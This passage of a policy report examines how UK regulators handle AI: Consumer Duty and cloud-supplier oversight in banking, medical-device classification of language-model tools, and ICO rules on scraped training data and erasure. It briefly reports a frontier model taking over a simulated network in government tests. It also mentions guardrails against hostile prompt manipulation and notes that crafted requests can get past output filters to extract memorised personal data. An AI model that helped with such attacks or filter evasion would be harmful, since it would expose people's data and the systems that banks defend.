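Since 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding harm they could have foreseen. The bank couldn't have known the date of the update, but it could have foreseen that one would come. The duty concerns what happens to customers, so it applies whichever company caused the error. The bank would have to find the people who missed out on lower payments and put things right for them. The FCA also expects firms to test AI with different kinds of customer, including vulnerable ones, and people behind on a loan are often vulnerable.

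When a bank outsources an important service, the PRA expects it to have a plan for leaving the supplier and a written contract that lets the bank and its regulators obtain information and carry out audits. Lewis Silkin notes that firms negotiating AI contracts now pay more attention to model updates. A large bank may win advance notice of changes, but a small one will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. The cheapest protection is to stay on a fixed version of a model, which some developers allow until a published retirement date, so that the bank can test the replacement first.

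Operational resilience rules require banks to identify their important business services, decide how much disruption to each would be intolerable, and stay within that limit. The rules suit an outage much better than a silent update that leaves the assistant available but makes its answers worse. They become more relevant once the bank finds the fault and turns the assistant off. Customers will wait a little longer if the bank has kept enough staff to answer the telephones, but if it cut those jobs when it introduced the assistant, turning the assistant off causes the disruption that the rules are meant to limit.

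All four sets of rules apply to the bank. A fifth, the critical third parties regime, applies to suppliers.

### Which suppliers the regulators oversee

The critical third parties regime came into force on 1 January 2025. The Treasury first used it in July 2026, when it designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle through their British or European companies (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The Bank, the PRA and the FCA began to oversee the four jointly on 13 July. The Society for Computers & Law reported five more designations later in the year. Some of the designated cloud suppliers also sell access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop models but are not cloud companies, were not in the first group.

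By law, the Treasury may designate a company only if it thinks that a failure or disruption of the company's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026).

A designated company must follow six fundamental rules, including to act with integrity and to be open with the regulators. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares these rules to the high-level principles that bind financial firms. The company must also meet more detailed requirements on cyber security, incident reporting and how it manages changes to the services that the financial system depends on.

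That last requirement is the closest British law comes to a rule about silent updates, but it may not help the bank in the example. If the bank buys directly from a developer that the Treasury has not designated, the regulators can act only through the bank. If it buys the same model through Microsoft's or Google's cloud, the regulators can question the cloud company, but the detailed requirements apply only if the financial system depends on the model service. It almost certainly doesn't depend on one bank's assistant, but it might depend on a service that fifty banks used to assess loans. Even then, the regime concerns resilience, so the regulators could ask whether the supplier had tested the update and could reverse it. The bank would still be responsible for whether the new model tells people about lower payments.

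The regulators also have few credible penalties. They can criticise a designated company in public, or restrict or forbid its services to financial firms, but they can't fine it. Forbidding banks to use Amazon's cloud would cause the disruption the regime exists to prevent, so the threat is hard to believe unless the withdrawal were spread over years. The regime's main benefit is that regulators can now learn about a supplier's problems directly from the supplier, instead of piecing them together from dozens of banks. An outage that hit many financial firms at once in October 2025 showed why they wanted this, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) notes.

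### The argument over "wait and see"

In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to harm. It called for clearer guidance from the FCA and stress tests for AI, and wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

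On 1 April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed with the Treasury Committee that AI has broad and probably long-term implications, but did not accept that the Bank was taking a wait-and-see approach (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). According to Law360's *AI in UK financial services* (2026), the FCA was already arguing, in a review of AI that it opened in early 2026, that its existing rules give firms room to innovate while still letting it control the risks.

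The industry mostly agreed with the regulators about new rules. Firms in the Bank and FCA survey named existing data protection law as their largest regulatory burden, ahead of any rules specific to AI. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, asked in *Agents of Change* (2026) for practical guidance on agents, more openness from technology suppliers, and progress on the critical third parties regime. These requests overlap with what the committee wanted, perhaps because banks would like the regulators to obtain information that banks can't get by contract. Meanwhile, the government was pressing firms to use more AI. It called for "rapidly scaled AI across the entire sector" in its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on 14 July, the day after oversight of the first four suppliers began.

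By early December the authorities had done a good part of what the committee asked, while still rejecting its criticism. The Treasury had designated the big cloud companies. The FCA had published its examples of good and poor practice and said that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses, but it had written no new rules. The Bank had promised a stress test in 2027. The committee was unfair about the regulators' efforts to monitor AI, but its criticism of how long they took to act was fairer, since the regime for suppliers had been in force for eighteen months before it covered any company.

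Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's FPC, also saw no need for new regulation. He argued in November that AI agents raise the old problem of people delegating work to someone whose aims differ from theirs, and he emphasised governance, transparency and accountability under current rules. The comparison works well for an agent that trades for one firm but less well for a shared model, because a bad trader affects the fund that hired them, while a faulty update would reach every firm that uses the model.

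### After Claude Mythos

The financial authorities reacted faster to Mythos than to most other developments in AI. In AISI's tests, it took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, an obvious concern for banks, which attackers target constantly. In spring 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on cyber attacks that use frontier AI. RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* (2026) reports that they told firms to control access tightly, secure their networks, protect their data and consider automated defences fast enough to match an AI-driven attack. For recovery, they referred firms to guidance from October 2025. Much of the statement, like the NCSC's advice, therefore repeated familiar measures but asked firms to act sooner.

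In July the Bank set up a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where financial firms with access to advanced models meet the regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). The firms can report what they find when they use the models on their own defences. In August Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote to the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026).

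Most firms in the October survey expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Lewis Silkin gives the share as 80% and Business Quarter as 88%.

In November the regulators proposed joint guidance on cyber risk, with a consultation open until 26 February 2027. The guidance would add no rules and would not apply to the British branches of overseas firms, but it would show firms what supervisors will look for when they judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) explains that frontier models help attackers turn a newly published software fix into a working attack within hours, by studying what the fix repairs. A bank may have to take its own systems offline to cut off an intruder, and may then breach its limit for disruption.

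The Bank's 2027 stress test of cyber and operational resilience will include a frontier AI scenario, and firms will have to show how they would respond and restore services. An exercise planned for December 2026 was to rehearse how the authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. The Bank is also updating CBEST, a scheme in which hired security experts attack a financial firm's real systems using current attackers' methods.

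Unlike AISI's ranges, CBEST tests a working bank with its own defenders. If the testers used models as capable as Mythos or Astra, regulators would learn how well a defended organisation withstands an attack, which AISI couldn't say in April. But no financial regulator has a general power to demand an unreleased model from an American developer, and AISI had just missed out on Mythos 5.1. Bailey told reporters on 26 November that countries, especially China, should cooperate more on testing models before and after release (Milliken and Seers, 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Until they do, the Bank may have to test British firms with models that attackers have already had for months.

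## Language models in health care and the definition of a medical device

The FCA supervises a bank whatever software the bank uses, but the MHRA has power over software only if it is a medical device, which depends on the purpose its maker states. This test suits language models poorly because one model can type up a consultation, summarise it, suggest a diagnosis and answer the patient's questions at home, and its developer may not have named any of these as its purpose.

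### The intended-purpose test

Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which apply in Great Britain, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer's label, instructions and advertising are the evidence of that intention. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) explains that this *intended purpose* also determines the product's risk class, the evidence the manufacturer needs and its duties after sale.

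The risk classes are I, IIa, IIb and III. For most Class I products, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA. Products in the higher classes must first be certified by an *Approved Body*, an outside organisation that the MHRA has authorised to assess devices. Software usually moves from Class I to Class IIa when its manufacturer intends it to allow "direct diagnosis", while software that only informs a clinician's decision tends to stay in Class I. The EU is stricter and generally starts medical software at Class IIa. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that draft regulations of May 2026 would keep most such software in Class I in Britain, and that the European Commission has proposed moving some medical software in the EU down to Class I.

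Members of the MHRA's expert committee have pointed out that nobody verifies the stated purpose of a Class I device when it enters the market. A firm can therefore avoid the cost of certification by describing its product's purpose modestly. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that manufacturers have placed many AI products in Class I themselves, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. There is no published count of how many of these products belong in a higher class.

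The test works for a stethoscope, but a product built on a language model can start doing something its maker never intended, and the maker may not notice.

### One patient and four products

Suppose a woman tells her GP that she has been tired for six weeks, and a blood test shows low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

The GP's first tool only transcribes what the GP and patient say. It is not a medical device, so nobody has to show the MHRA that it is safe. Two NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, still require the supplier and the GP practice to identify hazards and keep a record of how they control them. If the supplier changes the underlying speech model, it should review that record, but it does not have to report the change to the MHRA.

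An AI note-taking tool might add a summary to a patient's record, such as "Tired for six weeks. Haemoglobin low." Official advice on these tools has shifted. In April 2025, NHS England advised that plain transcription was probably not covered by medical device law, but that summarising with generative AI probably was. Two months later it warned NHS organisations against using tools that lacked device registration. According to HTN, the MHRA's later guidance is that tools intended solely for transcribing, summarising, drafting letters or suggesting clinical codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as devices. The MHRA advises users to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment. This leaves most of the work to the GP practice and its supplier, including finding out whether a new model makes the summaries worse.

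The MHRA's interpretation depends on a clinician reviewing the output. This is a fair reading of a law based on intended purpose, but it puts a tool that selects what goes into a medical record in the same category as a typist. The summary might omit that a patient takes blood thinners, and the next doctor will read the summary rather than the conversation.

The third tool adds "likely iron deficiency anaemia". If the manufacturer offers it for that purpose, it is a medical device, and the manufacturer must show that it is safe and performs as claimed. If the manufacturer says that the tool only supports the GP's judgement, it may put the product in Class I and certify the product itself. If the tool is meant to allow direct diagnosis, an Approved Body must examine the evidence. When the underlying model changes, the manufacturer must decide whether the change is significant. The Approved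 Body must review significant changes to products it has certified, but nobody outside the firm has to review a change to a Class I product before it affects patients.

At home, the woman types her results into a public chatbot. If its developer sells it for general use and tells people not to rely on it for medical advice, it is probably not a medical device, even if many people ask it about their blood tests. It probably would be one if the developer advertised it as a symptom checker. Nobody has to show the MHRA that a general-purpose chatbot's health answers are safe, and the developer can replace the model at any time without telling the regulator. The FCA has the same problem with general chatbots that answer questions about pensions.

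### The AI Airlock

The MHRA has been using a sandbox called the AI Airlock, in which it works with manufacturers on real products, to test where these lines fall. A pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. For the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, the agency chose seven products from 51 applications. Three of them, TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler, went through more than one test environment. The other four took part only in simulations, which were structured workshops with regulators, clinicians and manufacturers.

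| Product | What it does | What the trial explored |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes up consultations | When note-taking starts to influence diagnosis |
| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Chat and monitoring for weight loss | When wellness support becomes medical |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises hospital stays at discharge | How to control changes, including a new foundation model |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How to monitor a product with few patients |
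| DeepX AI | Sorts suspicious skin lesions by urgency | How to find and correct weaker results on some skin tones |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | Which measures of accuracy to use, and how to treat an improved version |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How to judge a system that detects more than pathologists do |

For TORTUS, about 39% of real consultation notes showed some evidence of content beyond the product's stated purpose when there were no active *guardrails*, controls that limit what the model can produce. With guardrails, the figure was 20%. A note-taking tool can therefore drift towards being a diagnostic one with no change to its label. The figures don't mean that a fifth of the notes were wrong, or that every note with such content contained a diagnosis.

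One of the two controls was designed to stop people from manipulating the model with hostile instructions. It reduced the drift considerably in simulated tests but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors were not trying to manipulate the tool. The other control, which finds and removes invented content, worked in both settings, so it probably accounts for most of the improvement.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the participating firms ran all the tests and did the analysis themselves. That makes the 39% more credible, since it is unfavourable to the product, and the benefit of the guardrails slightly less credible. The results also cover only one product, and another company's tool might drift more or less.

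Numan's product combined clinician-reviewed test results, a long memory of the patient and advice tailored to a condition. Each feature looked low-risk, but together they made the product seem like a medical device to the workshop participants. Although the participants had taken disclaimers seriously when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, they judged concrete products mostly by what the products did. They also found it hard to say what counts as direct diagnosis. Telling the tired woman that she appears to have iron deficiency anaemia is closer to a diagnosis than telling her that her haemoglobin is low, but either message could lead her to buy iron tablets.

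This suggests a more sensible test, based on both how a product behaves and what its maker claims. The MHRA recommended moving its guidance in that direction. Under a test based only on behaviour, however, a general chatbot could become a medical device by answering a user's question about anaemia, and its developer might respond by making it refuse all health questions.

### What the GP's check is worth

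Much of this arrangement assumes that a clinician reads what the tool has written. In real use, TORTUS had a *precision* (the share of its output that is correct) of 0.989, so about 11 in every 1,000 items were wrong. If the items are separate statements, the errors are independent and a typical note contains 30 statements, about 28% of notes would contain at least one error. Precision does not measure what a note leaves out.

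Some of the experts who advised the Airlock wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians replied that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy themselves, which is a reasonable defence of the tool. But people learn to stop checking a tool this accurate. A GP who finds nothing wrong in 50 notes will read the next one faster. The MHRA concluded that human review may not work as a fixed safety control for the whole life of a product. Workshop participants suggested monitoring how long clinicians spend reviewing notes and how much they edit them. These are indirect signs, since a quick approval may just mean that the note was good.

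### Changing the model on purpose

NHS England's Safe Summarisation is the most useful example for products that run on someone else's foundation model. Its team wrote a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out the changes a manufacturer expects to make, the evidence each one needs and how to reverse it. The plan covered changes to the model's instructions, the reference data, the monitoring and the foundation model. Before any change, the team checks measures such as how often the tool invents content, how closely it sticks to the source and how complete its summaries are. The change goes ahead only if every result meets its threshold and a person signs it off.

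The team found that replacing one foundation model with another could be a minor or a major change, depending partly on whether both belonged to the same family and reasoned in a similar way. It also found that clinicians' judgement was still needed when a second language model marked the summaries. A plan like this only works if the manufacturer knows a change is coming, but firms in the Airlock said that other companies' foundation models can change in ways that are hard to trace to a particular event.

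British law had no formal provision for these plans when the trials ran. *MHRA Publishes Draft Statutory Instrument for Future Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (Hill, 2026) reports that the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, published on 8 May, would introduce provisions for them, along with cyber security requirements for software. According to the MHRA's report, the provisions would apply only to products that an Approved Body oversees. They would therefore exclude Class I, which includes most medical software, and tools that only summarise, which are not devices. For those products, a plan would be good practice that a hospital could ask for in its contract.

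The draft's timetable was not settled either. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gave December 2026 as the proposed adoption date and June 2027 as the expected start, with three more years for manufacturers of general devices to adjust.

### How harm reaches the regulator

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must carry out *post-market surveillance*, collecting and analysing evidence of how the device performs in use. Stronger rules came into force in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, according to the MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations*. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Clinicians and patients can also report problems to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme, which is better known for reports of medicines' side effects.

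Both routes depend on someone connecting the harm to the software. Suppose the GP's summary leaves out the blood thinners and, four months later, a hospital doctor prescribes a drug that makes the woman bleed. The hospital will probably investigate the prescription. The GP may never hear about the bleed, and there may be no record of the original conversation. If the tool only summarises, it is not a device, so the manufacturer has no duty under device law to report anything.

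No published figure shows how many incidents go unreported, and one would be hard to produce because most of the missing cases are ones nobody recognised. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare: What The National Commission Has Found* reports that, in the Commission's call for evidence, many clinicians did not know that the Yellow Card scheme covers AI devices.

Incident reports are a weak warning of a bad update, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that GPs use a diagnostic tool 100,000 times a month and that it causes serious harm once in every 10,000 uses, or about ten times a month. If people trace one case in five to the tool and report half of those, the MHRA receives one report a month on average. An update that doubled the rate of harm would raise the average to two. But even without the update, two or more reports would arrive by chance in about 26% of months, so the regulator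 could wait a long time before it was sure that anything had changed. As with the bank's assistant, running old cases through the new model would be quicker, but the manufacturer would have to do it.

The MHRA accepts that its surveillance rules assume performance changes in separate, detectable events. It says manufacturers still lack clarity about what to monitor, how often, and which signals matter. Octopath, for example, found about 91% of what it was looking for, but the figure varied notably from week to week as the patients changed. Monitoring only the average would miss a bad week, while setting the alert threshold too tightly would trigger constant alarms.

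### The National Commission and the government's response

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare on 26 September 2025 as an independent advisory group. Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more post-market surveillance. Most asked for significant reform rather than a complete overhaul. People who answer such calls usually have a complaint or an interest, so the percentages are a poor guide to opinion across the NHS.

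The Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Several of them deal directly with the problems in the four products:

- Clearer definitions of which software is a device, and a classification system that deals with the weaknesses of self-declared Class I.
- Regulation by function, so that in a tool with many features the rules apply to the medical ones.
- Change control plans, and regular reports on how AI devices perform.
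- Staged authorisation, in which a new product starts in a few well-prepared hospitals while evidence builds up.
- Fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and an improved Yellow Card scheme.

In principle, regulation by function would suit a note-taking tool well, because the MHRA would leave the transcription alone and examine the feature that suggests diagnoses. In a product built on a language model, however, the same model may do both jobs, and TORTUS's results show that it can do one while performing the other. This approach would therefore work only if the manufacturer could switch off the diagnostic feature and test it separately.

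On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations and the MHRA announced the third phase of the Airlock. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on post-market surveillance and the safe management of AI devices throughout their life. The Department of Health and Social Care is funding the phase for three years. An outside evaluation of the second phase had found that participants were very satisfied with the discussions but impatient for them to produce clearer guidance.

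Accepting the recommendations did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists ten priorities for the following year, including a modernised framework for AI devices and stronger checks after sale. The Health Bill, which was still before Parliament in late 2026, may bring a further change. According to Mondaq's *Broad Changes To MHRA Proposed Under UK Health Bill*, government amendments would let ministers create a system in which the MHRA could license devices itself instead of leaving this to Approved Bodies. The MHRA would then hold the evidence for higher-risk products, but it would need staff who can assess them.

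### Objections from developers and clinicians

Developers complain mainly about uncertainty. ABHI (2026), the trade association for health technology companies, told the Commission that borderlines and risk classes are unclear, the rules are applied unevenly and enforcement is hard to see. techUK objected that regulators classify too much AI as a medical device and that the boundary with general-purpose AI is blurred. Its *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that two-thirds of industry respondents thought the current framework restricted innovation, and welcomes the proposals for function-based regulation and lighter oversight of low-risk tools.

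The Commission had the opposite worry, that some Class I products get too little scrutiny. Both concerns can be valid, because a firm that is cautious about borderline products may pay for a certificate it doesn't need, while a less cautious competitor goes straight to market. Clearer definitions and visible enforcement would help the cautious firm most, which is why ABHI asked for clarity. The MHRA's guidance on note-taking tools has already given developers much of what techUK wanted on classification, but the government has not yet built the checks that were supposed to accompany lighter rules.

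Doctors have been broadly supportive. The Royal College of Radiologists took part in the Commission's work and welcomed its report. Their main concern is liability. Across all groups, between 77% and 88% of respondents to the call for evidence thought that the law on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. About 40% of GPs reportedly use AI note-taking tools (Eastern Eye, *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*). If the law treats the GP's review as the safeguard, the GP is the obvious person to blame for an error the review misses, even one caused by an update that nobody mentioned. Some patients may also disclose less. In a University of Edinburgh study cited by Eastern Eye, people were less likely to disclose matters such as drug use if they knew that AI was processing the consultation. Their worry is partly about what happens to the recording, which data protection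 law covers.

To address liability, the Commission proposes that contracts state which risk controls the manufacturer and the health provider must each supply, so that frontline staff do not bear the whole burden after a product goes live. This would help the GP in the example if the contract required the software firm to test every new model before switching to it. But the firm, like the bank, can keep that promise only if its own contract with the foundation model's developer guarantees either notice of updates or a fixed version of the model.

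## Personal data used to train models

Data protection law covers almost any organisation that collects or uses *personal data*, meaning information about an identifiable living person, whatever the software is for. Developers train foundation models on huge collections of text that contain a great deal of personal data, so the ICO can question them about the training itself. The FCA and the MHRA usually have to go through a bank or a manufacturer, and the MHRA has no power over a language model whose maker names no medical purpose.

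### From consultation to supervision

In 2024 the ICO ran five consultations on how the law applies to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. It received replies from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public, according to its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). Most of the organisations were creative businesses, trade bodies, technology companies and law firms.

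| Topic | Opened in 2024 | Organisations that replied | Survey respondents who agreed with the ICO | ICO's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for scraping web pages | January | 77 | 19 of 31 | Updated |
| Keeping to a stated purpose | February | 46 | 12 of 16 | Kept |
| Accuracy of training data and outputs | April | 25 | 4 of 9 | Kept |
| People's rights over their data | May | 28 | 3 of 6 | Updated |
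| Responsibility of developers and deployers | August | 16 | 5 of 7 | Kept |

The ICO initially thought that most generative AI training probably needs as much data as *web scraping*, the automatic copying of web pages, provides. It dropped that assumption after respondents pointed out that publishers can collect personal data openly and license it. On people's rights, it warned developers not to overuse Article 11 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which relaxes some duties when an organisation can't identify the people its data is about.

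In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), the ICO complained of a "serious lack of transparency" about training data. In June 2025 it set out a strategy for AI and biometrics in *Preventing harm, promoting trust*. According to Inside Privacy's *The ICO's AI and Biometrics Strategy*, the ICO promised to seek assurances from foundation model developers about people's information, set clear expectations, and act if a model caused harm or risked doing so.

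The ICO chose 11 developers based on their likelihood of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of riskier training data. It paused its talks with one, X.AI, after opening a formal investigation into the Grok chatbot. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that the other ten (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI) had made changes or promised to.

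### The legitimate-interests test on two scraped pages

Suppose an American developer copies billions of web pages to train a language model. One page contains a parish council's 2011 minutes, which give a councillor's name, home address and mobile number. On another, a neighbour mentions that the councillor once had treatment for depression.

The developer needs a lawful basis under the UK GDPR for scraping personal data. The only one likely to apply is *legitimate interests*, which a developer can use only if it passes a test of purpose, necessity and balance. In 2024 there were five other bases, and the ICO thought they were unlikely to work for scraping. The councillor never consented and has no contract with the developer. No law requires the developer to scrape, scraping isn't needed to protect anyone's life, and a company has no public task to carry out. The Data (Use and Access) Act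 2025 has since added a seventh basis, but it covers only listed purposes such as national security and preventing crime.

The developer has to name a specific interest as its purpose. "Improving AI products" is probably too vague without more justification, according to the law firm TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), an account of the October report. The developer also can't just assume that innovation benefits society. A more specific interest would be building a model that can explain how local government works and write in the style of official documents.

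Being specific makes the necessity step harder. The developer has to show that it needs this data and could not reasonably use something less intrusive, such as licensed text or artificial data. Developers told the ICO that they can't train these models without scraping, because only the web offers enough varied text. Even if they are right, that may justify copying the minutes but not keeping the mobile number, which teaches a model nothing about local government. The developer could remove phone numbers and addresses before training.

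Finally, the developer weighs its interest against the councillor's rights and interests. She gave her number so that residents could ring her about potholes, and she doesn't know that the developer has it, so she can't object. The ICO calls this *invisible processing* and treats it as high-risk. She can't be assumed to expect it just because it is common in the industry. The developer also can't rely on court rulings that favoured search engines, partly because people can ask a search engine to remove a result. A developer must also consider people's livelihoods, and the ICO gives the example of a fashion model who loses work to a digital copy of herself.

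Good safeguards can tip the balance towards the developer, but in 2024 the ICO received little verifiable evidence that the proposed safeguards worked. Almost two years later, it still found weak assessments. TLT reports that firms had not named an interest for each type of data at each stage of development, explained whether they could have collected training data differently, or examined their safeguards in detail. Some privacy notices said only that training data "may incidentally include personal data". National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that many developers did not know enough about their datasets to say whether they contained personal data.

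The developers agreed to update their assessments and to publish or improve notices about training. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* adds that the ICO accepts a standalone notice as a way to inform people whose data came from third parties. This is a practical concession, since developers had argued that telling every person would take disproportionate effort. The councillor will therefore learn about the training only if she looks for the notice.

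The neighbour's post mentions the woman's depression. Health information is *special category data*, so using it also requires a condition under Article 9 of the UK GDPR, even if the developer did not intend to collect it. One condition covers information that a person has clearly made public herself, but here the neighbour published it. Another, for scientific research, might apply to some training, though the ICO doubts that these conditions cover all the sensitive data in a typical dataset. If no condition applies, the ICO recommends that developers avoid collecting the data or filter it out.

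### Erasing a phone number from a model

Suppose the councillor later finds that the developer's chatbot gives her mobile number to anyone who asks, and she asks the developer to erase it. The developer may hold the number in its stored training data and in the trained model.

Deleting her data from the stored data is simple once somebody has found it, but copies of the minutes may be on dozens of websites, and other people may share her name. If the developer says it can't identify her data, it has to tell her so and let her supply more information, such as the address of the web page. She can do that only if she knows which pages the developer copied, so a vague notice about sources makes her other rights harder to use.

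Removing the phone number from the trained model is much harder. During training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and each prediction slightly adjusts a huge number of parameters. Those parameters also store everything else the model has learned. No single entry contains the phone number, so it can't be deleted like a row in a spreadsheet. The model can still reproduce the number, especially if it appeared on many pages.

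The sure way to remove the number's influence is to train the model again without it, which is very expensive for a large model. *Machine unlearning* is an attempt to remove it by adjusting the existing parameters, but the ICO said in 2024 that current techniques did not work at the scale of large generative models, and it is still monitoring the research. An output filter is cheap and can stop the chatbot from printing the number, which may protect her from most callers. However, the number remains in the model, and a cleverly worded request can sometimes get round the filter.

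Checking the result is difficult too. In a hypothetical case where one in every 1,000 of the model's answers includes her number, a tester who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need roughly 3,000 attempts to reach 95%.

Some developers argued that their models don't store personal data. The ICO now judges this case by case. According to Hunton, it considers whether the model could distinguish one person from others, connect several records to the same person, or release training data that somebody tries to extract, as a chatbot does if it recites the councillor's number. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* notes that the regulator is also worried about passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to other services, which scraped pages sometimes contain.

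In 2024 the ICO required developers to be able to handle requests about training data and about any model that contains personal data. It said that filters might not be enough and that processing could be unlawful without effective tools. A developer that relies on legitimate interests can refuse to erase data if it has an overriding reason to keep processing it, though it is unlikely to have one for a private phone number. That exception doesn't apply to *rectification*, the right to have wrong information corrected, if the person can prove the mistake. So the councillor could have a stronger case for correcting a false claim about her than for erasing her real phone number.

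The supervision programme had more modest results. The ICO objected to developers refusing requests wholesale, and it wants people to have clear ways to submit and track them. TLT advises developers to explain any technical limits and justify each refusal. In practice, the developer might consider the councillor's request individually, delete the number from its stored data and add a filter, but the number would remain in the model's parameters until the developer trained a new model on the cleaned data. The ICO has not said that this satisfies the right to erasure. It acknowledged that current training methods make compliance with the law technically difficult, and it is raising the problem with the government.

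### Developers and deployers as controllers

Data protection law places most duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* only follows a controller's instructions. Two organisations that make those decisions together are *joint controllers*. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* explains that they must agree how to divide their responsibilities, though not necessarily equally.

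Suppose a British software firm builds a tool for local historians on the developer's closed model, and the tool gives out the councillor's number. Developers accept that they are controllers during training. Most told the ICO that they become processors, or controllers separate from the customer, once a customer uses the model. The ICO disagrees in many cases. The developer chose the training data, designed the model and set its safeguards, and those choices largely determine how the tool handles personal data. The developer and the firm are therefore likely to be joint controllers, whatever their contract calls them. A developer is also a controller when it uses customers' data to improve its own models.

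This rule helps the software firm, which cannot inspect the training data or change the model. But one trade body warned that the stronger party in a joint arrangement could push its duties onto the weaker one. The ICO can disregard a contract that misdescribes the parties' roles, but few small suppliers will want a dispute with the company whose model their product relies on.

With an open-weight model, the firm runs its own copy and the developer does not control what the tool does. Under the ICO's reasoning, which depends on who actually has control, the firm is probably the only controller for the tool, while the developer is still the controller for the training. Developers suggested using licences to keep later users within the law. The ICO replied that the licences would need effective data protection terms and that developers would have to ensure people followed them. One respondent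 called it "inappropriate" to make developers impose such controls and predicted a chilling effect on open-source AI. A developer would probably struggle to check on everyone who downloads a model. If the model contains the councillor's number, every firm with a copy may hold it too, and she would have to find and ask each of them.

*Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025), a joint article by ICO and CMA officials, presented UK law as supporting both kinds of release. However, Osborne Clarke's *ICO updates its views on using personal data in generative AI* (2025) notes that the ICO left open whether a deployer is liable for using a model that its developer trained unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, has said that deployers should make appropriate checks on how the developer trained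 the model. That gives firms in the EU some guidance, although a small firm may not learn much by asking the developer.

### Enforcing the law against developers abroad

Of the ten developers that promised changes, only Stability AI is British. Seven are American, Cohere is Canadian and DeepSeek is Chinese. The UK GDPR can apply to a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the UK or monitors their behaviour there. The ICO can demand information, order changes, and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

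Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of faces from the web for a search tool, has tested how far UK data protection law reaches. The ICO fined it more than £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data about UK residents. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the company fell within UK law and sent the case back. The ruling is a helpful precedent against scrapers, but Clearview's business depended on identifying individuals, and a language model's developer could argue that its own does not.

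Even a company with a large British audience can delay an ICO fine for years. In September 2026 TikTok dropped its appeals and accepted a £12.7 million fine that the ICO had imposed in 2023. A developer could release several generations of models in that time.

The ICO has more influence when a company wants to train on posts by its own British users, because the company needs to keep operating in the UK. The ICO's *Debunking data protection myths about AI* says the regulator raised concerns about LinkedIn's and Meta's training plans. Both paused that training in 2024, and Meta resumed after making it easier for users to object. The councillor may have no account with the company that scraped her details, so she can't threaten to leave. If the company has already published its model's weights, a British order can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

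### Should the ICO have ordered developers to retrain?

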